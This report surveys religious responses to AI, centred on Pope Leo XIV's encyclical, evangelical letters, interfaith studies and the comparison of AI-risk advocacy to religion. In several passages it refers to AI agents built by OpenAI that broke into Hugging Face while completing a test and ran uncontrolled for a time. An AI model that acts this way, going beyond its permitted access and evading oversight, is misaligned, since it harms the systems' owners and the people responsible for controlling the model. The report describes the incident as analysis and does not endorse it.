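On power, Leo uses subsidiarity, the principle that decisions should be made as locally as the common good allows. He applies it to AI companies as well as governments, and objects to letting "a handful of actors" dictate how data and algorithms are governed. He therefore says that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, isn't enough unless people can openly discuss which ethical framework the systems follow. Leo would object even to a superintelligence that obeyed one company perfectly, though it would relieve an engineer who feared only loss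 of control.

Leo's best-known demand is that AI "needs to be disarmed". He means partly ending the military and commercial race, and partly "preventing it from dominating humanity". With the second phrase, he is mainly attacking the idea that people with technical power have a right to rule, though out of context it could describe a machine takeover. This is closer to the American public's main worry, which is people misusing AI, than a warning about rogue machines would have been.

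Leo does state one of the facts that the argument for existential risk depends on. He writes that developers only partly understand their systems, because the systems are more "cultivated" than "built". Levin calls this the most important thing for the public to understand about AI, since a system that is grown can end up with abilities and goals that nobody intended. Leo doesn't draw that conclusion, and he never explicitly mentions AGI or catastrophic risk from AI.

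The omission is surprising because the Vatican had used the term before. *Antiqua et nova*, its doctrinal note of January 2025, mentions AGI by name in a warning against looking to AI for the fulfilment that believers find in God (quoted in Willison 2025, a software developer's blog). Levin says the note also mentioned catastrophic risk. The note came out months before Levin assembled his network, so ignorance of the idea can't explain why Leo left it out.

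Levin suggests that Leo was reluctant to discuss risks that depend on future technical capabilities, since Leo writes that any statement about AI may quickly become outdated. Field, in *The Pope isn't AGI-pilled*, also thought there were good reasons not to mention superintelligence. Some people in AI-risk circles offered the theological explanation that a machine takeover is hard to reconcile with the Second Coming of Christ. That explanation is doubtful if Levin is right that the Vatican's 2025 note mentioned catastrophe, since the Church held the same doctrine then.

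### What the advocates asked for and what they got

The Vatican did create new bodies and hold new meetings, though none was clearly the consultation Levin had requested. *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* (2026) reports that the day after signing the encyclical, Leo set up a commission on AI drawn from seven Vatican institutions. On 30 October he spoke to a group that included the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *Report from the Vatican*, Marcus (2026) says that Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell had spoken at a private meeting earlier that day. Tegmark is from the Future of Life Institute, which also has a programme for religious groups, and Russell is a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control. Marcus mentions Tegmark's recommendations for what "the commission" might put forward, but doesn't say whether they concerned AGI.

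| Request | Who made it | The Vatican's response by the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat AGI as a subject of its own | Levin's network | The encyclical does not name it |
| Hold a formal scientific consultation on AGI | Levin's network | A commission on AI in general |
| Accept help from scientists who take AGI seriously | Levin's network | Tegmark and Russell spoke at a private meeting |
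| No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public consent | Benanti | Leo supports a slower pace "at times" but does not set these conditions |

Levin's network may have had nothing to do with the apparent success in the third row, because Tegmark and Russell were famous enough for the Vatican to find them without his help.

### Olah at the launch

Levin had wanted to reach the Vatican before technology companies persuaded it to take a more relaxed view. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of the speakers when Leo presented the encyclical on 25 May. The headline of the Associated Press report by Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026) mentioned Anthropic's presence right after Leo's description of AI as an "instrument of domination, exclusion and death".

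Olah acknowledged that AI companies work under "incentives and constraints that can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". Wagman (2026) quotes him in an opinion article, connects his statement with Amodei's remark that AI companies are themselves "the next tier of risk", and asks what the Church and Silicon Valley know that governments don't. Olah's admission reflected poorly on his own industry, and it supported Leo's argument about power whether or not one believes in superintelligence.

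Olah and the pope also disagreed about AI consciousness. Leo writes that AI systems have no experiences and "do not feel joy or pain". Hale (2026), in *NYT: Anthropic Nearly Walked Out on Pope Leo XIV’s AI Encyclical*, relays a New York Times report that Olah saw an advance copy days before the launch and proposed withdrawing over its treatment of the subject. He attended in the end. According to WP Tech's *Gigant próbował przekonać Watykan. Chodzi o świadomość maszyn* (2026), a Polish account of the same report, Anthropic sought an open debate at the Vatican about whether AI might be conscious, but this did not change Leo's position. The news service Catholic Culture headlined its report *Anthropic cofounder made case to Vatican that AI could be conscious*.

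In his October speech Leo repeated the passage almost word for word. He added that giving machines rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave victims with nobody to hold to account. Benanti had also argued that AI systems must remain legal objects. Levin had praised the encyclical for leaving open whether future systems might suffer. That question is technically still open, because a system could suffer without being a legal person, but Leo now sounded less interested in it.

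Olah's reported failure is some evidence that the Vatican is hard to influence. He had a place on the stage and an early copy of the text, and Levin had gotten a letter to a secretary. But Leo had signed the encyclical ten days before the launch, so Olah probably saw it too late to have much chance of changing it.

### How other audiences received it

AI-risk advocates were both pleased and frustrated. Levin called the encyclical "wise and practical" and read Leo's call for disarmament as direct support for international work on AGI safety. He also wanted another encyclical soon, preferably before AGI arrives, which he said scientists expect within two to ten years. Others in the movement were blunter and thought Leo had avoided the hardest problems.

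One of Levin's objections is to the statement that AI systems "do not understand what they produce". He accepts it in the narrow theological sense he thinks Leo intended, but fears that ordinary readers will conclude that AI can't do anything dangerous that would require understanding in a person. The Hugging Face break-in shows why that conclusion would be mistaken, since the agents got in whether or not they understood, in Leo's sense, what they were doing.

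Levin also thinks Leo sometimes judges how a decision is made when he should judge its result. Leo opposes letting machines make lethal or irreversible decisions, partly because they lack conscience. Levin replies that a machine without compassion might still harm fewer innocent people. He makes a similar point about jobs. More than two million Americans drive large trucks, and crashes involving such trucks kill over 5,000 people a year in the United States. If self-driving trucks would prevent most of those deaths, as Levin believes, protecting the drivers' jobs means more people die in crashes. Leo could answer that someone must be accountable when a machine kills, and that the number of lives saved is a forecast. But even if machines made better decisions, Leo would still want a person to be responsible for the gravest ones.

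Technology workers responded differently from one another. Willison (2026), in *Notes on Pope Leo XIV’s encyclical on AI*, called the encyclical "some of the clearest writing I've seen" on the ethics of bringing AI into society. Marc Andreessen had earlier posted a meme mocking Leo's appeal for moral discernment. According to Transformer, the meme provoked an unusually large backlash, which Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, took as a sign of new openness in Silicon Valley. Other signs are anecdotal. Newport, in *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*, retells a philosopher's story of being surprised to see a technology leader at an optional Mass during a closed meeting at the Vatican.

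Policy commentators focused on power. On the legal and security site Lawfare, contributing editor Renée DiResta and Christopher Hale, who writes a newsletter about the pope, discussed why the encyclical is better read as opposing centralised power than as opposing technology. On that reading, libertarians who distrust large companies and trade unionists who fear for jobs can both support it without having an opinion about AGI.

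Leo had an unusual advantage with young people online because they already found him entertaining. Fortune (2026) reports that weeks before the encyclical, a group of young visitors got him to make the hand gesture from "6-7", a deliberately meaningless internet joke. People had also spotted him in Nike trainers, and the encyclical quotes Gandalf, the wizard in *The Lord of the Rings*. Such moments and references may have brought the encyclical to people who would never otherwise open one. But people can share a video of the gesture without reading the 42,000-word document about AI, so his viral moments are not evidence that he changed anyone's mind.

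The Economist/YouGov poll described earlier gives a rough idea of how the wider public saw Leo's views. Most Americans accepted the statement that AI lacks a body and feelings, which is almost exactly the passage in dispute between Leo and Anthropic. They probably believed this before Leo wrote it, so their agreement doesn't show that he persuaded them.

Evangelicals don't recognise the pope's authority, so the encyclical can persuade them only through its arguments. Leo addressed it to "all people of good will", and much of what he says about children, work and truth doesn't depend on Catholic doctrine. That might make it easier for evangelicals to accept, but this is inferred from the text, not from data on how they responded.

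### Catholic responses to the calls for a slowdown

When the heads of AI companies called for slower progress in September 2026, some Catholics could reply that Pope Leo had already discussed a pause. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, an article for the Jesuit magazine America, noted that he had done so long before the "recent pandemonium".

The encyclical supports a somewhat different slowdown from the one the companies had in mind. Leo defends "a slower pace in adopting AI", while Amodei wants developers to build more powerful models more slowly. A hospital that waits two years before letting AI read its scans is following Leo's advice, but waiting doesn't delay the next model. Benanti's conditions are closer to Amodei's concern because they apply to development.

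In October the theologian Charles Camosy told fellow conservatives that many people at AI laboratories share the Church's pro-human vision. In *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*, Camosy (2026) conceded that transhumanism, the ambition to transcend human limits through technology, has a foothold in Silicon Valley.

Leo's speech on 30 October came closer to the advocates' concerns than the encyclical had. He said a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences people can't adequately foresee or control. He criticised those who treat development as a race, and asked for international institutions with independent oversight. He also urged governments to take steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. The five main points that Marcus reproduces still do not mention AGI or extinction.

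### Who changed whose message?

The main evidence that the advocates changed the Church's message is similar wording. Levin had argued before the encyclical that people need to know AI is grown rather than designed, and Yudkowsky and Soares make the same contrast in their book. Leo then made it too. But he could have picked up the phrase from several sources, because the idea is common among AI researchers and he had scientific advisers of his own. One of them, the anthropologist Marcelo Suárez-Orozco, whom Science Friday interviewed, belongs to one of the academies that Levin had hoped would run the consultation.

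There is better evidence that the Church kept its own message. Leo chose his papal name partly because he saw a parallel between AI and the Industrial Revolution, and he was speaking about dignity, justice and labour before Levin had a network. So he started with a message about work and added a little of what the advocates knew about how AI systems are made, rather than softening a warning about extinction.

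The Church doesn't seem to have changed Levin's main message either. He asked for attention to AGI in 2025, and again after reading the encyclical. But he now uses the pope's words to explain AI risk, and he discussed the encyclical as a podcast guest in *ChinaTalk's Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude*. In his commentary, he extends Leo's warning to scientists about "morally neutral" work to the possibility that they build a superintelligence that wipes out humanity. This could teach Catholics to connect Leo's warning with the risk of extinction, but it could also lead secular readers to believe that Leo said more than he did.

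Dated drafts of the encyclical would help settle the question. If AGI appeared in an early draft and later disappeared, someone at the Vatican decided against including it. If the passage about "cultivated" systems first appeared after a meeting with advocates, their claim to influence would be much stronger. A formal consultation on AGI would give Levin what he asked for. But by now the Hugging Face break-in or the companies' own warnings could have prompted it, so researchers would also need to know who proposed it and when.

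Researchers could test for influence in the other direction by comparing what members of Levin's network wrote before they approached the Vatican with what they wrote after the encyclical, and doing the same for AI-risk advocates who had no contact with the Church. Suppose the share of articles that discuss dignity or work rose from 10% to 40% in the network and from 10% to 25% in the other group. The encyclical itself and news about jobs could have affected both groups, so only the extra 15 percentage points would suggest an effect of personal contact. Even that difference might have another cause, since advocates already drawn to Catholic ideas would have been the most likely to join the network.

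## How have evangelicals, Muslims and other believers received the warning?

On 21 May 2025, a year before Pope Leo published his encyclical, the American evangelical ministers Samuel Rodriguez and Johnnie Moore released an open letter to President Trump about AI, *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). Rodriguez, president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, had spoken at Trump's first inauguration. Moore, who founded a public relations firm, had served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign.

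### The letter to the "AI President"

Moore and Rodriguez wrote as admirers. They called Trump "the AI President", credited "Divine Providence" with making him the world's guide on AI, and told him God had positioned him for "such a time as this". The phrase comes from the Book of Esther, in which a queen risks her life to ask the king to spare her people, so evangelical readers would probably have seen it as a duty as well as a compliment.

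They mainly asked for an advisory council, including ethicists and people of faith, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They did not want AI development to slow down, and on the race with other countries they wrote, "We must win." But they added that America should not do whatever it takes to win. They wanted the country to quickly develop useful tools for medicine and other everyday needs, and opposed building "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

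This distinction lets a reader be enthusiastic about AI and still oppose superintelligence, but it is harder to apply to real systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were built as tools by OpenAI, which gave them a test to complete, and for a while nobody was controlling them. Moore and Rodriguez did not explain how to tell when a tool has become an uncontrollable machine, or who should decide.

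Winning the race is also in tension with respecting that limit. Perrigo notes in the Time article *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that Trump had embraced the idea of a race with China to reach AGI first. If that is the race America must win, winning it could mean building the machines the ministers opposed. An official could therefore quote the letter in support of either racing or restraint.

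Journalists did something similar. Perrigo opened with the dangers of out-of-control AI and of automating human labour. *Trump praised by faith leaders for AI leadership* (Parks, 2025), published by Fox News, opened with the praise before turning to the caution. Moore seems to have wanted both the praise and the caution. In The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council*, he described himself as "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist" and warned against repeating the "bad, paranoid policy" that he blamed for halting American nuclear power for 30 years.

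The Future of Life Institute hosts the letter on its website, and Perrigo reports that its representatives shared it with journalists. According to the institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*, the letter was launched at a conference in Washington where the institute's president, Max Tegmark, joined Moore on a panel. By the institute's account, Tegmark had urged the Catholic Church seven months earlier to draw a clear line between helpful tools and a "digital god" that people could not control. The ministers' distinction is so similar that they may have taken it from the institute. But Moore and Rodriguez evidently had views of their own, because the institute had asked for a pause in 2023 and they wouldn't even ask for a slowdown.

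About a dozen prominent evangelicals backed the letter at its release, and the list later grew to 32 names. The signatories include Doug Clay, head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination. Five of the 32, including Rodriguez, hold posts in Rodriguez's organisation. Clay can reach many congregations, but his signature doesn't show how many of their members agreed with him or had heard of the letter.

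### Chatbots, children and state laws

By the end of 2025, Christian leaders were making more specific requests. Chow (2025) reports in *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*, also for Time, that 43 faith leaders urged Congress in November not to use the annual defence bill to override state AI laws. A separate coalition that included the National Association of Evangelicals asked the House of Representatives to rein in chatbots.

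Many of them were thinking of young people. Michael Grayston, a pastor in the Austin area, feared that a teenager in a crisis would find it easier to confide in an AI companion than in friends, keep doing so, and become increasingly isolated. Michael Baggot, a Catholic priest, had counselled Megan Garcia after her son's suicide. He also advises the makers of Magisterium AI, a chatbot that answers questions about Catholicism, so he does not oppose the technology altogether.

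Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies and Brad Littlejohn run a network of religious leaders, technologists and policy writers that meets weekly. Chow reports that its members circulated letters defending state laws, worked privately with Steve Bannon's podcast team, and helped shape the final text of Senator Josh Hawley's bill on AI companions. If so, the network has had more influence over a bill than the letter to Trump is known to have had.

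The sequence resembles the plan of Trippenbach and colleagues, who want campaigners to start with concerns about jobs and children and work towards laws that also reduce existential risk. Defending state laws might help, because a state could legislate on catastrophic risk as well as on chatbots. A bill about AI companions probably wouldn't help, and its supporters may not want any limits on superintelligence.

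Littlejohn told Chow that more and more conservative Christians were realising they disagreed with the Trump administration's wish to accelerate AI. Such a shift could matter a great deal, because white evangelicals are roughly a quarter of American voters. But the claim is an organiser's impression, and the surveys of churchgoers described earlier did not cover it.

### AI as an idol

In autumn 2026 Joseph Hutchinson, a 74-year-old Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina, told his congregation that "AI wants to be God." Higgins (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *AI Has a God Problem* that questions from the congregation of about 150 had prompted the sermon. Hutchinson said that in roughly 50 years of preaching he had never heard as much anxiety about anything, including war and the economy, as he was now hearing about AI.

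Christians have mostly interpreted AI as an idol, as a sign of the end times, or as something God expects people to manage responsibly. Many combine these views, as Hutchinson did by starting a sermon about a false god with the Book of Revelation. No survey appears to have counted how many believers hold each view, and claims about what each leads people to do rest largely on inference.

An idol is something people make and then treat as a god. The Vatican's doctrinal note of January 2025, which Perrigo quotes, warned that AI may be more seductive than older idols because it can speak, or seem to. Vic Gundotra, the executive in The Christian Post's *Former Google exec warns AI could become idol* (2026), said the prospect of AI becoming an idol "keeps me up at night". Several of the British Christians who spoke to Evangelicals Now instead used the Tower of Babel, the biblical story of people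 building a tower to heaven. David Wilkinson said that ever since Babel people had used technology to seek fame, fortune and "security outside God".

Believers can accuse either the people who use AI or the people who build it of idolatry. A believer worried about users might stop asking a chatbot for moral advice, which does nothing to slow the AI labs. But if the idolatry lies in trying to make a god, believers have a reason to oppose superintelligence even if engineers learn to control it.

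This view could also make people complacent. Biblical writers mock idols as powerless, with mouths that can't speak and eyes that can't see. A churchgoer who thinks of AI as an idol may conclude that it is a fraud and can't do much harm. David Watts, a materials scientist quoted by Evangelicals Now, reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. He called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable a myth based on a materialist worldview, and argued that machines could completely replace humanity only by using robots, which need electricity. If superintelligent robots did appear, he expected rival factions of them to destroy one another. Such a conflict could still harm people nearby, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without robots.

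### AI and the end times

Some Christians fit AI into biblical prophecy. An article in The Dallas Express suggests that an advanced AGI could be presented as a counterfeit messiah who brings peace and abundance. The article suggests that the machine would more likely be a tool of the Antichrist, the great deceiver whom many Christians expect before Christ's return. It argues that AI couldn't be the Antichrist himself because scripture describes a person.

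The billionaire investor Peter Thiel has almost reversed this argument. Chow reports that he has suggested in lectures that the Antichrist might use hostility to AI to gain political power. Andrea Sparks, who campaigns against online child exploitation in Texas, said of Thiel's remarks about regulation, "It blew my mind." Thiel gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in Rome in March 2026. According to The Washington Stand's *AI, the Antichrist, and the Battle for Authority in the Digital Age* (2026), the Vatican's newspaper called him "an agent of chaos". So a believer who expects the Antichrist could oppose either the AI companies or the people trying to regulate them.

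Warnings from secular experts can strengthen belief in prophecy without making people want to prevent the disaster. Hutchinson told Higgins that the more people hear predictions of doom, the more they say that "the preacher must have been right". For those listeners, a scientist's warning about extinction is good evidence for the Book of Revelation, but it is less clear that it gives them a reason to press politicians for action.

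Research on climate change gives some support to the fear of resignation. *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance to Addressing Global Climate Change* (Barker and Bearce, 2013) found that Americans who believed in the Second Coming were less likely to want government action on global warming, even after adjusting for party. Barker and Bearce's explanation was that people who expect history to end see less point in paying now for benefits far in the future. This may apply less to AI, because many who warn about it expect the danger within a few years.

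Other Christians draw confidence from the same expectation. The Christian Post's *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026) says Jesus Christ will have the final word and asks how Christians can use the technology to spread the Gospel. Someone with that faith might work on AI safety calmly, or might leave the matter to God. In The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026), N.T. Wright, a British New Testament scholar, dismissed speculation about the Antichrist as a "very American" concern and urged Christians not to surrender the responsibility God has given them.

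### Stewardship and the neighbour

Wright's appeal to responsibility reflects the idea of stewardship, the belief that God has entrusted the world to people and will hold them to account for it. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, used the same idea in a Wall Street Journal article, *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, writing that "we must shape AI before it shapes us" (Kim, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Southern Baptist Convention, America's largest Protestant denomination, had already resolved in 2023 to "proactively engage and shape these emerging technologies".

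The closest religious equivalent to the secular worry about losing control may be a worry about losing dominion, the authority over the earth that God gives humanity in Genesis. *Gov. Wes Moore frames AI fears in 'biblical terms'* (The Christian Post, 2026) reports that Maryland's Democratic governor believes many people dislike AI because it represents a loss of control over what God gave to humans and not to robots. Permanently losing that authority would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition, even if nobody died. Moore was guessing at other people's motives, though, and nobody seems to have tested whether his explanation persuades them.

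Stewardship gives believers the least excuse for resignation, since a steward who does nothing has failed. But a steward can also try to shape a technology by helping to develop it. Lacey (2026), in *The Black Church Writes AI's Next Chapter*, urges Black faith leaders to take part in developing AI so that their communities are not left out. A church that follows this advice may get fairer products without taking a position on whether anyone should build a superintelligence.

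Gavin Merrifield, who heads the British group Christians in Science, started from concern for one's neighbour. He told Evangelicals Now that people should ask whom a technology benefits most, and how. He accepted that AI "potentially endangers much" but was cynical about the companies' calls for "caution", which began just as their share prices looked shaky, when others had been calling for it for years. He objected to who was giving the warning, and might have been more receptive to someone who had called for caution earlier.

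### Does it help to argue from the audience's own values?

Campaigners who talk to churches about dominion are attempting moral reframing, which means arguing for a position from values the audience already holds. Most experiments on it have studied political rather than religious groups. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), Feinberg and Willer gave Americans different messages in favour of protecting the environment. Conservatives became more favourable to it after reading about pollution as contamination, which appeals to a concern for purity, than after reading about the harm people do to nature. *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), by the same researchers, found that conservatives supported same-sex marriage more when the argument stressed that gay couples were patriotic Americans.

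Goldberg and colleagues (2019), in *A Social Identity Approach to Engaging Christians in the Issue of Climate Change*, found that a message about caring for God's creation increased Christians' concern for the environment. This is probably the best experimental support for a stewardship message about AI, though AI is not part of creation in the way a forest is, and the aim of the warning is not to care for AI.

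Other results are less encouraging. In *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, Bernauer and McGrath (2016) tested whether Americans would support climate policy more if they heard about its benefits for jobs, health or community instead of the usual risks, and found little difference. They varied the practical benefits more than the moral values, so they did not refute Feinberg and Willer. But a new reason may not change the minds of people who have heard about an issue for years.

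A clean test of moral reframing changes the reasons for a request but keeps the request the same. Moore and Rodriguez's letter added providence, patriotism and the value of work to the reasons in the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, but it also dropped the request for a pause. If evangelicals preferred their letter, that could be because it asked for less. A researcher could separate the two effects by asking churchgoers to support the same law, such as a ban on superintelligence until scientists can control it, and giving some of them a secular argument, others an argument from dominion, and others no argument.

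Religious language might even make people more open to advice from AI, which the campaigners don't intend. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports eight experiments with 2,462 participants in total. People who had been thinking about God were more willing to consider AI recommendations on matters including food, investment funds and dental treatment. The researchers argue that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans are fallible, so they rely less on human advisers.

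A sermon that warns against AI also makes people think about God, which could in principle make them slightly more willing to take dental advice from a computer. Accepting such advice is very different from being unworried about extinction, and a strong sense of human fallibility might also make someone less inclined to trust the engineers. The effects of religious reminders have not always replicated. Gomes and McCullough (2015) used a much larger sample to repeat a well-known experiment in which religious words had made people more generous to strangers, and found no such effect. They tested generosity rather than attitudes to AI, but their result is a reason to wait for independent replications of the AI finding before basing a campaign or a worry on it.

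### What British religious leaders said

The broadest evidence from outside American Christianity comes from *Resilience, Religion and Robots* (2026), for which Fenton and Shannahan of Coventry University interviewed 28 British religious leaders for about an hour each. Most were Christians, and Muslims were the next largest group, followed by smaller numbers of Hindus, Buddhists, Jews and Sikhs. The two researchers read and sorted the transcripts separately before comparing results.

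Almost all the leaders doubted that large technology companies would put the public before profit. Most felt that AI isolates people and weakens communities, and many feared that it would invent or distort scripture. One Muslim leader knew of people who had received fake Quranic verses from ChatGPT. But many leaders used AI themselves, especially for paperwork, and one Jewish leader recommended it for recipes.

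Fenton and Shannahan write that possibly the greatest threat their interviewees raised was the concentration of wealth and power in a small group of technology entrepreneurs. A Unitarian minister expected "a few gods at the top" and everyone else to be subjugated. The fear was of people using AI, as it was for Pope Leo and for most Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll.

The interviews can't show that these leaders were unconcerned about extinction. The researchers deliberately focused on present uses of AI rather than speculative ones, so the subject had little chance to come up. Even so, a Church of England chaplain compared the present moment to the discovery of nuclear fission. The researchers also chose people who already knew something about AI, and they warn that ordinary believers may know less.

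In another comment, a Unitarian leader said the "existential threat" lay mainly in "the potential loss of human moral confidence". A minister may take "existential" to refer to the meaning of life, where an AI researcher would think of extinction. Some of the evangelicals who told Reuters/Ipsos in 2023 that AI threatened humanity may have meant a moral or spiritual loss of this kind, so pollsters who want to know about extinction should probably use that word.

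### Other faiths in their own words

Muslims, Jews, Latter-day Saints, Buddhists and Hindus have said a good deal about AI, but little about catastrophe in the statements gathered here. Several of the clearest statements come from guest articles on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and its guest writers may be more interested in its concerns than other believers are.

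The institute's Islamic contributor wants people to keep "the option to say no" to AI, both individually and collectively. This is close to the fear of losing control, since a society that can't switch a system off can no longer say no to it. Its Buddhist contributor worries about a future of "nearly effortless satisfaction and frictionless choice", so a campaigner who promised that safe AI would satisfy every desire would be describing what this writer fears. The Hindu contributor is more hopeful and wants AI to improve welfare, sustainability and "spiritual evolution".

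Jewish writers often begin with the belief that God made people in his image. In their review of earlier writing, Fenton and Shannahan list the danger that AI could become more powerful than its creators as one Jewish concern. This is about as close as any of these traditions comes to the standard argument for existential risk. One Buddhist they interviewed borrowed a complaint from *Jurassic Park* that scientists were too busy asking whether they could to ask whether they should. Moore and Rodriguez had asked Trump almost the same question.

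Leaders of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints have taken a measured view of AI. Gerrit Gong, one of the church's apostles, told an interfaith meeting in Rome in October 2025 that AI is "neither the sum of, nor the solution to" all our problems and opportunities, according to Deseret News (2026). The church's handbook, as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes AI as a useful tool for teaching that cannot replace divine inspiration. Gong also spoke at a meeting in Salt Lake City that November, where scholars and church leaders discussed how Latter-day Saints should respond to AI risks.

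A single religious position on AI is hard to find. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who took part in a roundtable on shared principles, told the Inquirer that "Religious communities see priorities differently." Sikhism's central governing body, for instance, has banned using generative AI to depict gurus or sacred texts, while a Hindu priest spoke approvingly to the Coventry researchers about a robot elephant that blessed worshippers at a festival.

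### Grants, and a pilot in churches and mosques

The Future of Life Institute has been trying to bring these communities into the debate since at least 2024. Its own list of events includes a meeting of Christian and Muslim leaders in Nigeria, a consultation with 25 African bishops and archbishops in Nairobi, and a gathering of politicians and spiritual leaders in Haridwar, India. The Nigerian leaders agreed that religious leaders should help steer their country's use of AI, through education and governance.

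In 2026 the institute chose 16 religious projects for funding. Its *Request for Proposals on religious projects* offered $30,000 to $300,000 per project, up to a total of $1.5 million. Eleven of the projects are Christian (including one by Latter-day Saints), two are Muslim, one involves both Christians and Muslims, one is Hindu, and one is Jewish. The recipients include the Gospel Coalition, a leading evangelical website, and a group of Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa who plan a declaration on AI.

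Applicants had to propose "red lines", meaning uses of AI that their tradition considers unacceptable. The institute let them choose the lines but gave as an example the sentence about uncontrollable machines from the letter to Trump. If several of the resulting declarations reject uncontrollable superintelligence, their agreement will be weaker evidence than it appears of what believers independently think.

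The call for proposals also invited polling of religious opinion, which would have helped fill the largest gap in the evidence, but none of the 16 published summaries mentions a poll or an experiment. The institute made its decisions in or around May 2026 and asked for early results within a year, so it is too soon to judge the projects.

An earlier grant paid for work in ordinary congregations. In October 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organisation, and AI and Faith, a network of experts, announced a pilot for non-denominational evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) describes discussion guides, short videos and reading lists that pastors and imams could adapt, and a website to direct members to public consultations on AI. The plan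 depends on communities trusting their own clergy.

In March 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* (2026) announced the project's expert advisers and described the materials as still to be developed. AI and Faith's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* page also describes the trial in churches and mosques as still to come. No results appear to have been published.

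A useful result would be more than a count of videos watched. The organisers could draw lots to decide which congregations receive the materials now and which receive them six months later, and survey both groups in between. They would need more congregations than they might expect, because people who worship together tend to think alike. Statisticians allow for this with the formula

effective sample = number of people ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

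where m is the number of people surveyed in each congregation and ρ measures how much more alike they are than people from different congregations. Suppose the organisers survey 50 people in each of 20 congregations and ρ is 0.05. The 1,000 answers are then worth only about 290 independent ones, and the margin of error on the difference between the two groups grows from about 6 percentage points to about 12. Surveying 25 people in each of 40 congregations would cost the same number of interviews and be worth about 450.

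## Why is AI-risk advocacy compared to a religion, and does the comparison discredit it?

Religious believers who call AI an idol are usually criticising the people who build or use it. Other critics use religious language against the people who warn about AI risk, calling them prophets, a new church or a doomsday cult.

AI-risk advocacy resembles a religion in both its beliefs and its community. Superintelligence would be a power far above humanity, able to destroy it or perhaps give it everything it wants. Its arrival has a rough date, since Levin cites forecasts of AGI within two to ten years. People can still be saved if they act rightly in time, by halting the research or by learning to make AI safe. A small community heard about the danger early, has its own vocabulary and founding texts, and is trying to warn everyone else. Levin also hoped to convert the Vatican, or "AGI pill" it.

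People who compare AI-risk advocacy to a religion may mean that its ideas come from religious ones, that the movement behaves like a sect, or that its warnings are false. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### Where the ideas come from

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the best-known case that ideas about AI have religious origins. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) listed three elements of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: alienation from this world, a longing for a heavenly one, and the belief that people will receive purified bodies to live there. He found all three in popular science books about robots and AI.

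*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) describes how the roboticist Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil lamented that human minds learn slowly and then die. They thought technology would inevitably advance until machines far surpassed people, and that people would then escape death by copying their minds into machines. They also expected to bring back the dead as simulations. Almost all the authors Geraci studied rejected the Jewish and Christian God, but Kurzweil called this work a "spiritual quest".

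Moravec and Kurzweil looked forward to this future, so Geraci was describing a hope rather than a warning. But the hopes and the warnings are related. Levin, for example, works at Kurzweil's laboratory. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, note that many people now think of human extinction when they think about AI. They also report that Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI, argues that both the hopes and the fears come from anxiety.

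The warnings fit Geraci's pattern less well than the hopes do.

| | Ancient apocalyptic writers | Moravec and Kurzweil | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Mortal bodies limit the mind | Companies are building something they can't control |
| What is coming | God's new kingdom | A world of immortal machine minds | Human extinction |
| Can people prevent it? | No, God has decided | No, progress is inevitable | Yes, governments can forbid it |
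| Who is saved | The righteous | People who copy their minds into machines | Everyone or no one |

Yudkowsky and Soares describe an approaching power, as religious accounts of the apocalypse do, but they don't describe a fixed plan or a chosen few. Advocates who also promise an age of plenty if AI turns out to be safe are closer to Moravec and Kurzweil.

Geraci's comparison with Japan supports the idea that religion influences how a society imagines its machines. When the first industrial robots arrived in Japanese factories, Shinto priests sometimes performed ceremonies for them, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Japanese writers had religious ideas about robots too, but those ideas did not include a story about the end of the world.

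In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Gebru and the philosopher Torres argue instead that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI are rooted in twentieth-century eugenics, and that its builders talk about "safety" to evade accountability. They group seven overlapping movements under the name TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, and longtermists give great weight to people who might live in the distant future. Torres makes the comparison to religion elsewhere, calling longtermism a "disturbing secular religion" in an article linked from DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page published by Gebru's research institute.

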